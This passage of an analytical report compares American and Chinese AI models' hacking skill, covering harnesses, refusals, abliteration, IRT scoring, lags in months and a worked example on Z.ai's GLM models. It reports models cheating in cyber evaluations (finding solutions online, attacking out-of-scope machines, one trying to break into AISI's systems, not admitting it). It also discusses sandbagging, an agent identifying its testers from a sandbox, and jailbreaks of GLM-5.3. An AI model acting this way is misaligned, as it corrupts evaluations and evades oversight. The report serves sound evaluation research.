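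AgentFlow, a separate project that Riegler and colleagues cite, searches automatically for better harnesses. It is more relevant to states because it used a much stronger model. The same model scored from about 20% to 80% on 89 command-line tasks across publicly ranked harnesses. AgentFlow also used an open-weight model to look for flaws in a widely used web browser and found ten previously unknown ones. The browser's maker confirmed all ten, and two let an attacker escape the browser's sandbox. The search took 192 GPUs and seven days. At the $2 an hour that Hyperstack charged for an H100, it would cost about $65,000.

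Riegler and colleagues accept that restricting models gives defenders time, but reply that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on AISI's expert tasks within weeks, so the time gained against a whole class of skills is short. They also agree that taking away the best models would stop the typical attacker, because few people can build an effective harness. But they argue that it would not stop state-backed groups, which have the expertise and are among the main targets of the policy. This is the most important reply for a comparison of states, although states differ in how many such experts they have. Riegler and colleagues also concede that testing on one small program with planted flaws provides little evidence about real software.

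Riegler and colleagues explicitly don't claim that the harness matters more than the model, because they never tried a larger model in the same system. Liu and Han provide some evidence that the model matters more. They cite a benchmark on which five harnesses differed by 4.9 points with the same model, while twelve models differed by 16.8 points in the same harness. In their own tests, Claude Opus 5.5 solved at least 36 of the 45 hardest tasks in every harness, and no Chinese model solved more than 27 in any. These results show that swapping one general harness for another wouldn't close a gap of that size. They don't measure the gap between countries, because several of the Chinese models were small, cheap versions.

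### Prompts and numerical precision

A prompt can change a score even when the task stays the same. For its mathematics tests, CAISI used a prompt from Z.ai that asked for an explanation, an exact answer and a level of confidence. Without it, scores were 5 to 10% lower. That drop is larger than the gap of at most 2.2 points between GLM-5.2 and the best American model on any of the three tests. If CAISI had used a plain prompt for GLM-5.2 and well-chosen ones for the American models, it would have reported a clear American lead in mathematics that came mostly from the prompts.

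It is unclear whether prompts matter as much in hacking. Z.ai's prompt probably helped partly by making final answers easier to identify, which probably matters less in a capture-the-flag puzzle, where the answer already has a fixed form. A prompt could help in other ways, such as by reminding an agent to keep notes or try another route when it gets stuck. A developer knows best which prompts suit its model, so testers who don't ask for its advice are likely to understate that model's ability more than that of other models.

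Numerical precision probably had little effect on the results. CAISI ran GLM-5.2 at 8 bits per parameter rather than 16 because Z.ai seemed to serve its own customers the 8-bit version. To check for errors, CAISI reproduced two of Z.ai's published results, one on science questions and one on mathematics. Those tasks are much shorter than a break-in, where small losses of accuracy might add up over hundreds of steps. Any such loss would understate the Chinese model's ability relative to the American models, which CAISI used through cloud services and didn't compress itself.

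### Refusals and safeguards

CAISI tested the American models with their service-level safeguards off. An open-weight model such as China's GLM-5.2 has no outside safeguards when it runs on a tester's own server, unless the tester adds them. GLM-5.2 and the American models all kept their trained-in refusals, so both countries' models faced the same kind of restriction in the capability tests.

Any remaining refusals make a test understate what the model can do for a state that has the weights, because that state can remove them. One method, abliteration, alters the parameters that make a model refuse. Removing refusals would have improved the Chinese models' results only a little. GLM-5.2 never refused in ten exploit-writing tasks, each allowing up to 300 turns, although it refused most of 30 direct questions with an obviously malicious purpose. DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused AISI's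 short tasks, mainly those that involved reverse-engineering software, and AISI got around this by asking again a few times.

CAISI gives no matching figure for refusals by the American models with their external safeguards turned off. If they refused more often than GLM-5.2, the actual American lead is larger than the measured one, at least for an agency that can get a version without refusals. For an agency that has to use the public service, the measured lead is too large, and the error can be much greater than in the first case.

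Testers can find some of these problems by reading the transcripts, which record everything an agent wrote and did. In *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts*, AISI describes a review of 6,390 transcripts that found refusals by the agents and faults in their tools. Either can make a run count as a failure without showing much about the model's hacking skill. If a tool works badly with one developer's model, that model's country will appear further behind than it is.

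### Cheating

Cheating can make a model's score too high. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, published in July 2026, defines cheating as breaking a test's rules or going outside the task to reach the goal by a shortcut. An AI monitor checked records of cyber tests, and every model AISI examined had tried to cheat at least some of the time. The models searched the internet for solutions, attacked machines that weren't part of the task, and probed the testing software for the answer. In one task that a set-up error had made impossible, a model ran code on an outside service to try to break into AISI's testing systems.

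The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* puts GPT-5.4's rate of attempted cheating at 14.1%, and ThreatCluster's *AI Models Caught Cheating in Cybersecurity Evaluations* (2026) puts Mythos Preview's at 7.8%. The real rates may be higher, because these figures include only attempts that the monitor detected. If every one of these attempts had succeeded undetected on a task that the model would otherwise have failed, GPT-5.4's score would have been about 14 percentage points too high and Mythos Preview's about 8.

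The actual effect on AISI's published scores is probably much smaller. AISI reads transcripts by hand before it publishes, and says that to the best of its knowledge no model has cheated successfully in the results it reports. Asking the models whether they had cheated wouldn't have been enough, since they didn't reliably admit it and said that cheating was wrong less than half the time. Cheating may affect other testers' results more, because of less careful checking or bad luck. AISI says that it significantly affected an evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol by METR, an American organisation that tests AI models.

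AISI's analysis covered five models, all from OpenAI or Anthropic, so it can't show whether cheating inflates one country's scores more than the other's. Chinese models take shortcuts too, at least in coding tests. Liu and Han found that DeepSeek and Qwen models downloaded the published solution in 71% of attempts in early runs with internet access. They discarded those runs and blocked access. This rate isn't comparable with AISI's, because the tasks and the opportunities to cheat were different, but it suggests that a test with open internet access could badly overstate a Chinese model's capability. AISI gives its agents open internet access in some cyber tests, according to its *Incident Report*, so the transcript checks are more important in those tests.

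A model that cheats in a hacking test by breaking into the testing software has shown some ability to hack, whereas one that looks up the answer has shown only that it can search. Testers should exclude both results from the score but report the break-in separately.

AI graders can also inflate scores by different amounts for different models. In another experiment, Riegler and colleagues tried 225 times each to get harmful instructions from GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4. AI graders judged that GPT-4o had complied in 60.9% of attempts and Claude in 40.0%. One of the researchers then read the answers graded as successes and found usable harmful content in 45.8% of the attempts on GPT-4o and none of those on Claude, whose "successes" were often neatly structured refusals. The graders had therefore understated the difference between the two models. Most cyber tests avoid this problem because a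 program checks whether the model found the flag, but CAISI used AI graders to judge answers to its malicious questions.

### Models that recognise a test

A model may behave differently if it can detect that it is in a test. In April 2026, AISI reported that it had run OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent, in a sandbox on its research systems. Despite AISI's precautions, the agent worked out the organisation's name, the identity of its human operator and some of AISI's recent research. Testers therefore can't assume that a model is unable to identify where it is running.

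A model's belief that a network is simulated could raise or lower its hacking score. The model might attack the simulated network more readily and then refuse to attack a real one, in which case its score would overstate what an agency could do with it. This would mainly affect closed models, because an agency with an open-weight model can remove the refusals.

A model could also do worse on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. It might do so because of something it learned in training, or because its developer trained it to fail certain tests. Riegler and colleagues cite research showing that models can strategically underperform on tests. Suppose the leader can solve 70 of 100 tasks and the follower 60. If only the follower deliberately fails a quarter of the tasks it could solve, it scores 45, and a lead of 10 points looks like 25. If only the leader does this, it scores 52.5 and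 appears to be behind.

Developers in both countries could have a motive to hide their models' abilities from testers. A Chinese developer might want to avoid American sanctions, and an American one might want to avoid another order like the one that took Fable 5 offline in June. But developers also sell models on their skills, and a model built to underperform in coding tests might disappoint customers too.

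CAISI's report on GLM-5.2, AISI's study of open-weight models and the joint assessment of Kimi K3 by UK AISI and CAISI are the main official tests of Chinese models, and none mentions any sign of sandbagging. This is weak evidence that it didn't happen, because none describes a specific check for it. AISI has separately tested ten methods of detecting sandbagging in a staged exercise.

Testers can more easily check whether they are seeing a model's best performance when its weights are open. CAISI ran GLM-5.2 on its own servers, so Z.ai couldn't recognise the testers' account and give them a weaker version. Testers with the weights can also retrain a model on hacking tasks and see whether its score rises by more than the training should cause. With a closed model, they need the developer's help to retrain it, and have to trust that the version they receive is the one a government customer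 would get.

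## Turning scores into a gap between countries

In tests that CAISI ran in April 2026, GPT-5.5 beat DeepSeek V4 Pro by 39 percentage points on hacking puzzles and by 7 on software repairs, and the two tied on one set of competition mathematics problems. CAISI uses a method from school examinations to combine such results into a single ability score for each model, and then converts the difference between countries into months. A plain average would treat a point on an easy test as equal to a point on a hard one, and it wouldn't work for models that had taken different tests.

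### Abilities and difficulties

Psychologists use item response theory (IRT) to compare students who answer questions of varying difficulty. CAISI treats AI models as the students and test tasks as the questions. In the simplest version of IRT, which CAISI chose, each model has an ability θ and each task has a difficulty δ. The chance that the model solves the task is the logistic function of the difference:

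P = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

A model whose ability equals the task's difficulty has a 50% chance of solving the task. The chance approaches 100% as ability rises further above difficulty and 0% as ability falls further below it.

The formula is easier to use with odds, the chance of success divided by the chance of failure: odds = e^(θ − δ). If models A and B try the same task, the difficulty δ cancels out and the ratio of their odds is e^(θA − θB). A's advantage in odds is therefore the same on every task, so a single number can describe the gap. Statisticians call this property specific objectivity, and Stanford AIMS Lab's *Models* lists it among the reasons for the formula's special status in measurement.

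CAISI can't observe θ or δ directly, so it estimates them by finding the abilities and difficulties that best fit a table of which models solved which tasks. It gives each of its five subjects equal weight, and each benchmark equal weight within its subject, so a benchmark doesn't count for more just because it has more tasks. In the standard form of this fit, a model's estimated ability is the value at which its predicted number of successes equals its actual number, regardless of which tasks it solved. A model that is excellent at mathematics and poor at hacking can therefore get the same ability score as one with the opposite strengths.

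The method can also compare models that never took the same test, as long as other models link them. Suppose A beats B by 100 points on one test, and C beats B by 150 on another. C is then 50 points ahead of A. This works only if both tests measure the same skill. Any errors in B's results also affect the comparison between A and C.

CAISI reports abilities on a scale like the Elo ratings used in chess, where 400 points is a tenfold change in odds:

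ratio of odds = 10^(difference in points / 400)

Only differences matter on this scale. Adding 500 to every ability and every difficulty wouldn't change any of the predictions, so a model with 1,200 points isn't twice as good as one with 600. A 400-point increase multiplies a model's odds of solving a task by ten, which raises a 1% chance to 9% and a 50% chance to 91%. The Decoder described this as a tenfold jump in probability, but that is roughly true only for tasks a model almost never solves.

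### DeepSeek V4 Pro's 460 points

CAISI put DeepSeek V4 Pro at 800 points and GPT-5.5 at 1260. The difference of 460 points means that GPT-5.5's odds on any task are about 14 times as high, since 10^(460/400) is about 14. How much this matters depends on the task:

| GPT-5.5's chance of solving a task | V4 Pro's chance | Difference in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1% | 9 |
| 50% | 7% | 43 |
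| 79% | 21% | 58 |
| 90% | 39% | 51 |
| 99% | 88% | 11 |

GPT-5.5 solved 71% of the hacking puzzles and V4 Pro solved 32%, so GPT-5.5 solved a little over twice as many, not 14 times as many. Most tests include some tasks that both models solve easily and some that neither can do, which brings their total scores closer together. For example, a test could have 100 tasks, of which both models solve 30 and both fail another 30. If their chances of solving each of the other 40 are 79% and 21%, they score about 62 and 38.

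Both ability scores have a 95% margin of error of 28 points. If the errors are independent, the gap is 460 points, plus or minus 40, which corresponds to odds of between 11 and 18 to one. By the same calculation, V4 Pro's 51-point lead over GPT-5.4 mini, a small American model, could be due to chance.

The margins don't account for the choice of subjects, which greatly affects the size of the gap. V4 Pro trailed GPT-5.5 by 39 percentage points in hacking and 33 in abstract reasoning, but by an average of only 2 in mathematics. The average gap is 20 points if the five subjects are weighted equally and 14 if the nine benchmarks are, because three of the benchmarks are mathematics tests on which both models are nearly perfect. CAISI doesn't average percentages like this, but its weights have a similar effect on the ability scores.

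V4 Pro's hacking score is also partly an estimate. CAISI tested the model on only some of the 285 puzzles and used IRT to fill in the rest. The usual method is to estimate each missing puzzle's difficulty from other models' results, then calculate the chance that this model would have solved it. For a model with 800 points, a missing puzzle with a difficulty of 600 would add 0.76 of a success, and one with a difficulty of 1,000 would add 0.24. If CAISI calculated V4 Pro's points from all five subjects, the model's good mathematics results would have raised its hacking score. CAISI's report doesn't explain how the estimate was calculated or give the number of puzzles the model attempted.

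### From points to months

CAISI plots each model's ability against its release date and fits a least-squares line to each country's leading models. It measures the lag between the countries as the horizontal distance between the two lines. CAISI concludes that the American frontier tends to lead the Chinese one by roughly eight months.

Suppose the American line stands at 600 points in January 2025 and rises by 50 a month, and a Chinese model scores 900 in March 2026. The American line passed 900 in July 2025, so the Chinese model is eight months behind. By March 2026 the American line has reached 1,300, which is 400 points ahead. In general:

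lag in months = gap in points / leader's progress in points per month

If the American models had been improving by 100 points a month, the same 400-point gap would be a lag of only four months.

Another way to measure the lag is to find an earlier model with the same score. CAISI also did this and found that V4 Pro performed similarly to GPT-5, which came out about eight months earlier. The two methods agree in this case, but they can differ widely after a sudden jump in capability. Epoch AI estimated in June that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend in hacking skill, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months. A model that matched it five months later would be five months behind by the matching method but two months ahead of the old trend line.

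### One model, several lags

V4 Pro's lag also depends on the tests:

| Tests | Closest American models | V4 Pro's lag |
|---|---|---|
| Those DeepSeek chose to report | Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 | about 2 months |
| AISI's short hacking tasks | Opus 4.5 | about 5 months |
| CAISI's five subjects | GPT-5 | about 8 months |
| AISI's simulated company network | all stronger, including Sonnet 4.5 | probably over 7 months |

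AISI didn't give a lag for the last row. But Sonnet 4.5 was seven months old and not a leading model, so the leading models had presumably passed V4 Pro's level even earlier.

The five-month lag in the second row is less certain than it looks. According to the newsletter Import AI (2026), AISI's chart puts V4 Pro between GPT-5, from August 2025, and Opus 4.5, from November 2025. Leading models come out every few months, so a small change in V4 Pro's score could make GPT-5 its closest match instead of Opus 4.5 and increase the lag from five months to eight.

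### AISI's estimate for open-weight models

The best evidence on hacking alone is the AISI study of July 2026, which estimated the lag of open-weight models at four to seven months. AISI gave GLM-5.2 and V4 Pro five attempts at each of its 70 short tasks and ten attempts at The Last Ones, its simulated attack on a company.

On the short tasks, GLM-5.2 performed about as well as Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex at all four levels of difficulty. Import AI puts the lag behind Opus 4.6 at 4.3 months. On The Last Ones, GLM-5.2 got only as far as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. The range "four to seven months" therefore combines two results for one model and isn't a margin of error. V4 Pro's result on the simulated network probably falls outside that range. AISI considers the longer lag weaker evidence because it has far fewer simulated networks than short tasks.

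The open-weight models were also cheaper. AISI compared costs on tasks that both models in a pair solved every time:

| Open-weight model | Cost per task | Closed model it matched | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | $6.12 | Opus 4.6 | $15.17 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | $0.28 | Opus 4.5 | $12.50 |

These figures use the developers' advertised prices. AISI ran the open-weight models through other providers, so its own costs may have differed. Still, an agency could attempt about 45 such tasks with V4 Pro for the price of one with Opus 4.5.

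AISI says the lag has narrowed from the six to ten months it found in internal tests of open-weight models released between January and September 2025. The two models' short-task results support this, since their lags of about four and five months are both below that range. The evidence from longer attacks is weaker, because GLM-5.2's lag of almost seven months and V4 Pro's probably longer lag both fit the 2025 range.

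A lag also shows only when the leader was as good as the follower is now, not how far ahead the leader has since moved. GLM-5.2 matched models from February 2026, before the large jumps that AISI saw in Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 in April. AISI warns that its result doesn't predict whether open-weight models will repeat those jumps. By July, GPT-5.6 Sol and Mythos 5 could nearly complete The Last Ones, according to The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*. GLM-5.2 averaged 11 of its 32 steps.

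### How much a month is worth

Models can improve a great deal during a lag of a few months. One way to measure this improvement is the time horizon, which is the length of task a model can complete at a given success rate, measured by how long the task takes a human expert. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports a horizon of 16 minutes for Sonnet 4.5 at an 80% success rate, with up to 2.5 million tokens per task.

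In February 2026, AISI estimated that the time horizon of the leading models had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. If a follower is on the same path as the leader but some months behind, the ratio of their horizons is:

leader's horizon / follower's horizon = 2^(lag / doubling time)

A four-month lag then means the leader can handle tasks 1.8 times as long as the follower can, and a seven-month lag means 2.8 times. If the leader can reliably do tasks that take an expert five hours, a follower seven months behind can reliably do tasks that take about 1 hour 45 minutes. The gap matters most to an agency when the tasks it needs done fall between those two lengths.

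Other estimates of the doubling time give different ratios. AISI's estimate in November 2025 was eight months. Lyptus Research, a safety research firm, tested models with ten professional security experts and found a doubling time of 5.7 months since 2024, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*. The last row shows the ratio if progress were even faster.

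| Doubling time | Ratio with a 4-month lag | Ratio with a 7-month lag |
|---|---|---|
| 8 months (AISI, November 2025) | 1.4 | 1.8 |
| 5.7 months (Lyptus) | 1.6 | 2.3 |
| 4.7 months (AISI, February 2026) | 1.8 | 2.8 |
| 3 months (invented) | 2.5 | 5.0 |

The gap could therefore shrink in months while growing in capability. With an eight-month doubling time, the 2025 lag of six to ten months gives a ratio of 1.7 to 2.4. With AISI's newer estimate of 4.7 months, the 2026 lag of four to seven months gives a slightly larger ratio of 1.8 to 2.8. But the newer estimate also covers 2025. If 4.7 months was the right figure for 2025 too, the ratio that year was 2.4 to 4.4, and the gap has narrowed by both measures.

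AISI's estimate is fairly stable, ranging from 4.1 to 5.0 months when any single model is left out. METR's results for software tasks, which test a broader but related skill, imply 4.2 months. The main difficulty is that AISI is running out of hard tasks. Only six take an expert eight hours or more, and the longest takes 12. Mythos Preview solved all six every time, and GPT-5.5 solved five every time. Both models were well above the trend, but AISI couldn't tell in May whether progress had sped up or the two were exceptions. Most task lengths are also experts' estimates rather than timings of people doing the tasks.

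### What release dates hide

Every lag depends on release dates, so developers' delays before release can distort it, as the inventory of each state's models showed. Two versions of a model can also share one name. Epoch AI found that an early version of Mythos Preview was very close to GPT-5.5 in hacking skill, while the version Anthropic gave its partners in April was much stronger. The April version was the first model to finish both of the simulated networks AISI then had. If testers say a Chinese model has matched Mythos Preview, the lag depends on which version they mean and when that version existed.

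Some models also have more than one release date. Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and its weights on 27 July. The second date is the relevant one for a state that wants its own copy. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that Google gave Gemini 4 Argon to selected partners on 30 September, 13 days before its public release. Differences of this size matter little when the estimated lag is eight months, but they matter more to a claim that the lag has shrunk by one month.

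The usual way of measuring the lag also measures the follower when its lag is smallest, on the day it releases a new model. Suppose a country releases a model every six months, and each one matches a leading model that is five months old. On release day, the country's best model is five months behind. Just before the next release, it is 11 months behind. The lag averages eight months, but testers who measure only new models would report five.

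### Criticisms of CAISI's estimate

Outsiders can't fully check CAISI's estimate of an eight-month gap, because some of the tests are private. V4 Pro did especially badly on two of these, the non-public version of ARC-AGI-2, which tests abstract reasoning, and CAISI's own PortBench, which tests rewriting programs in another programming language. V4 Pro scored 44% on PortBench, while GPT-5.5 scored 78%. A critic could argue that a government body with an interest in American success built a test on which the Chinese model did poorly.

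Evaluators have a good reason to keep tests private, though, because developers can train their models, deliberately or not, to do well on public ones. Epoch AI cites some evidence that developers of open-weight models do this more aggressively, which would make the gap look too small on those tests. This could explain part of the difference between V4 Pro's two-month lag on DeepSeek's chosen tests and its eight-month lag on CAISI's. DeepSeek may also have reported the tests on which its model did best.

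CAISI committed to its set of tests before it saw the results, so it couldn't drop those on which V4 Pro did well. It used DeepSeek's recommended settings and reproduced one of the company's own results, on science questions, to check that the model was running properly. It kept the harness and the weighted token budgets the same for all models. But committing in advance doesn't prove that the set is balanced, since testers can often guess which tests will favour which developers.

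For hacking, the more serious weakness is that CAISI tested so little. It used a single cyber benchmark of capture-the-flag puzzles, and V4 Pro attempted only part of it. The joint assessment of Kimi K3 by UK AISI and CAISI improved on this by including a trend chart for cyber skill alone, but K3's position on that chart is based on 41 tasks.

IRT may also be a poor fit for AI models. *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?* (Jiang, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) points out that standard IRT tools come from human testing, whereas AI tests usually have far more questions and fewer test-takers, whose abilities may fall into clusters. CAISI's trend chart used 35 models. If 34 of them fail a task, the results show that it is hard but give little information about how hard. CAISI's version also assumes that every task separates strong models from weak ones equally well. Epoch AI's general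 index uses a more flexible version, with three kinds of parameter instead of two, but it also has to estimate them from limited data.

### The dispute over whether the gap is widening

The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* said CAISI's May chart showed a widening gap between American and Chinese models. It contrasted the chart with an index from Artificial Analysis, an independent testing company, that showed a roughly constant gap, and suggested that CAISI probably had a political agenda. But in its written report, CAISI says that the United States tends to lead by about eight months, not that the gap is widening.

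Other measures also give different gaps. Epoch AI once estimated the average lag of open-weight models in general ability at three months, and later at four months for the period since January 2026. Rogelberg (2026) reported in April that, according to Stanford University's annual AI Index, China had nearly closed the gap in Arena scores, which are based on people's votes for the better of two models' answers.

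| Measure | What it compares | Change in the gap |
|---|---|---|
| CAISI's chart, five subjects | US and Chinese models | widening, as The Decoder reads it |
| Artificial Analysis, general ability | US and Chinese models | roughly steady |
| Arena votes | US and Chinese models | nearly closed |
| Epoch AI, general ability | closed and open-weight models | from 3 months to 4 |
| AISI, hacking | closed and open-weight models | from 6–10 months to 4–7 |

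Some of these results are compatible, because a gap in points can widen while the lag in months stays the same. Suppose the leader scores 100, 200, 400 and 700 at six-month intervals, and the follower reaches each score six months later. The gap between them grows from 100 points to 200 and then 300. If the leader is speeding up, CAISI's chart could show a widening gap in points while AISI found a shrinking lag in months.

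The last row of the table is the most relevant here because it is the only one about hacking, and Irregular's results give it some further support. At the end of 2025, every publicly tested model scored 0% on CyScenarioBench, the company's test of long attacks. Closed models began to solve parts of it in early 2026, and Kimi K3 did so by the summer. Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* concludes that the distance to the frontier may be shrinking on some long tasks. But a model that has solved its first task may still be far behind one that solves a third of them, as Mythos 5 did.

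Epoch AI's cyber index put the lag at six to seven months in October, based on GLM-5.3, which scores 160. The leading closed models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, both score 171. Mantell and Stewart caution that some of the scores come from only a few tests. The October estimate doesn't show that the lag has grown since AISI's July study, because Epoch AI and AISI use different tests.

The leaders may have pulled further ahead since then, judging by the two Astra models' success on Zero Energy in AISI's results of 1 December. The lags from July and October measure how quickly Chinese models reached earlier, easier levels, so they can't show how long Chinese developers will take to match that success.

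## Worked example: the GLM models, June to October 2026

Z.ai released GLM-5.2 on 16 June 2026 and announced its successor, GLM-5.3, on 14 August. By the end of October, government testers in three countries, an American competitor and a private testing company had measured the hacking skill of one or both models. Several of them used ExploitBench, the test with 41 known flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine. We can therefore see how much scores differ when the model and tasks stay the same, and how quickly a published gap between two countries goes out of date.

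### GLM-5.2 in July

CAISI (2026) completed its assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2 on 8 July and published it on 17 July. It judged the model similar in cyber skill to Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released in February, and similar in overall ability to GPT-5.2, released in December 2025. GLM-5.2 therefore lagged the frontier by about four months in cyber skill and about six months in overall ability.

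CAISI reported these scores on its two cyber tests. The ExploitBench figure is the share of all available flags that a model captured.

| Model | ExploitBench (%) | Hacking puzzles (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 21.4 | 39.3 |
| Opus 4.8 | 38.1 | 48.4 |
| GPT-5.5 | 40.7 | 70.5 |
| Mythos Preview | 57.2 | 65.6 |

GLM-5.2 trailed Mythos Preview by 36 points on ExploitBench. But Mythos Preview wasn't on general sale, and GPT-5.5, the best of the others, led GLM-5.2 by only 19. On the puzzles, GPT-5.5 did better than Mythos Preview and led GLM-5.2 by 31 points. A newspaper could accurately have reported an American lead of anywhere from 19 to 36 points that July, depending on which model and test it used.

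### Two scores for the same model

On 23 July, six days after CAISI's report, UK AISI and CAISI gave GLM-5.2 a score of 24% on ExploitBench in their assessment of Kimi K3. They didn't explain the change from 21.4%. The change is small but almost three times the standard error in CAISI's first report, so it is unlikely to be due to chance.

The testers may have combined repeated attempts differently. If a model captures five flags in one attempt at a flaw and five in the next, with four in common, its average is five, but its pooled score, which counts every flag it captured at least once, is six. Z.ai's model page, *GLM-5.3*, describes pooling three runs this way and lists GLM-5.2 at 24.4%. When Japan's AI Safety Institute later gave GLM-5.2 a single attempt at each flaw, it scored 21.0%. So CAISI's first figure looks like an average and its second like a pooled score.

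None of the testers has confirmed this. Z.ai's page also lists Kimi K3 at 32.2%, which matches the 32% from the British and American testers. The page describes Z.ai's own ExploitBench runs only for GLM-5.3. Z.ai may have copied the two older scores from the government testers, in which case the matching scores are not evidence of a shared method.

### What Z.ai reported about GLM-5.3

Z.ai made cyber results a selling point of GLM-5.3. The model's page includes a third test, ExploitGym, in which each task requires the model to turn a known flaw into an attack that runs code and retrieves a secret text. Z.ai used 869 of these tasks.

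| Test | GLM-5.2 | GLM-5.3 | Fable 5 / Mythos 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CyberGym, flaws triggered (%) | 77.2 | 84.5 | 83.8 | 83.6 |
| ExploitBench (%) | 24.4 | 54.4 | 78.0 | 76.5 |
| ExploitGym, tasks solved in 2 hours | 29 | 105 | 181 | 216 |
| ExploitGym, tasks solved in 6 hours | 39 | 130 | 247 | 293 |

The fourth column needs two labels because the sources name different versions of the model. Z.ai called it "Fable 5 (w/ fallback)", the public version, which passes hacking requests to Opus 4.8. Baptista and Chen, reporting for Reuters, attributed the CyberGym and ExploitBench figures to Mythos 5, the version without those safeguards. They are probably right, because CAISI measured Opus 4.8 at 38.1% on ExploitBench, and a model that passed hacking requests to Opus 4.8 could hardly have scored 78%.

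GLM-5.3 came first at triggering flaws but was 24 points behind at exploiting them. The Axios headline *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* fits the first result much better than the second.

Speed also affected the ExploitGym results. Z.ai set a time limit for each attempt and adjusted it for each model's usual speed for customers, 115 tokens a second for GLM-5.3 and 40 for Kimi K3. With two hours per task, GLM-5.3 solved 105 tasks and Kimi K3 solved 36. With six hours, they solved 130 and 70. Part of GLM-5.3's lead therefore came from its speed, which matters little to an agency that can leave its agents running overnight.

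Z.ai held back the weights for two weeks while it tested the model's safety, giving access only to selected security partners, as Axios reported. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* contrasts this temporary limit with the permanent registration rules at OpenAI and Anthropic. Z.ai acknowledged that it couldn't control what people did with the weights after their release.

### The same base model, trained further

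A developer trains a base model on large amounts of text and code, then shapes its skills and behaviour in post-training. GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3 have the same base model, and according to *GLM-5.3*, every gain came from post-training. GLM-5.2 solved 29 ExploitGym tasks in two hours, and GLM-5.3, announced 59 days later, solved 105.

Z.ai called this cyber capability "emergent" and said it had developed faster than the company expected. But it was partly deliberate, as Axios reported that Z.ai had trained the model specifically to find vulnerabilities by having it practise cyber tasks in controlled environments. Z.ai may still have been surprised by the size of the improvement, because it had also trained the model on other work. GLM-5.3's score on DeepSWE, a software engineering test, rose from 46.2 to 66.9, and better programming probably helps with writing exploits.

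The June score measured only what Z.ai had taught the base model by then, so it did not show how much more the same base could learn. An analyst who waited for the next main training run before revising their estimate of Chinese capability would have missed the improvement from GLM-5.2 to GLM-5.3. The two models are the same size, so an agency already running GLM-5.2 could switch to GLM-5.3 on the same machines.

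### CAISI and Anthropic in September

CAISI published its assessment of GLM-5.3 on 17 September. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) reports that CAISI put the model about four months behind leading American systems. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 appeared in April, four months before GLM-5.3's announcement.

CAISI's ExploitBench result for GLM-5.3 was about 9.8 flags out of 16, or 61%, according to the Japanese news report *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (日本時事新聞, 2026). This is higher than the 57.2% CAISI gave Mythos Preview in July, but it doesn't mean GLM-5.3 had overtaken Mythos Preview, because the 61% takes the best of three attempts at each flaw and the July figure was probably an average.

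Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) compared GLM-5.3 directly with Mythos Preview for Anthropic in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*. Blanco (2026), in *GLM-5.3*, reports that GLM-5.3 produced a working exploit in 50 of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview in 56. Chance alone could explain this difference. With this many attempts, the true success rates could plausibly differ by anything from about six percentage points in Mythos Preview's favour to three in GLM-5.3's.

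On ExploitGym, though, Mythos Preview appears to be clearly better. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reported that Mythos Preview solved 157 of 898 tasks, or 17%, in two hours. GLM-5.3 solved 12% in Z.ai's runs. The comparison is rough because different people ran the tests and counted time differently. ExploitGym also covers the Linux kernel and many other programs, and GLM-5.3 may have come closer to Mythos Preview on browser flaws than on software in general.

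Fasano and colleagues also got around GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated tests with simple techniques that failed against Claude. This weakness matters for criminals who rent the model from a hosting company, but it matters little for a state with its own copy.

### Why 56 of 410 doesn't contradict 20 of 41

UK AISI and CAISI had reported in July that the leading American models exploited an average of 20 of the 41 ExploitBench flaws (49%) to run their own code. Mythos Preview succeeded in 56 of 410 attempts (14%). A reader comparing the two percentages might conclude that Mythos Preview was far weaker than its American rivals.

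The 410 attempts were made on 41 flaws, so Anthropic presumably tried each flaw ten times. The 56 successes could then have come from as few as six flaws, each exploited nearly every time, or from as many as all 41, and the success rate would be the same in either case.

Suppose a model has a 28% chance of exploiting each of 20 flaws and no chance with the other 21. In ten attempts at every flaw, it would succeed about 56 times. The number of flaws it exploits at least once depends on how often it tries:

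| Attempts at each flaw | Flaws exploited at least once | Share of the 41 flaws |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | about 6 | 14% |
| 3 | about 13 | 31% |
| 10 | about 19 | 47% |

The published counts for Mythos Preview also rise with the number of attempts. The Center for AI Safety's *ExploitGym and ExploitBench* reports 18 flaws. Cheng and colleagues report 21, because they combined three ordinary attempts with three in which the harness prompted the model to keep working. The figure of 20 of 41 is an average over the most capable models of July, not Mythos Preview's own score.

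For most agencies, the count of flaws is probably more useful than the success rate, because they can develop an exploit on their own copy of the browser, where failures waste only time and money. A model that fails in nine of ten attempts to write an exploit may still produce one that works every time against the target.

### Irregular's simulated attacks

In October, Irregular tested GLM-5.3 on CyScenarioBench, its set of 13 long attack scenarios modelled on real incidents. In each scenario, the agent has to choose a route, carry out steps that depend on one another, and recover when something fails. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that the model completed three of the 13 at least once and refused none. It used a compromised application to reach internal services, built alternative connections through the network, and wrote and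 repaired its own tools for extracting data.

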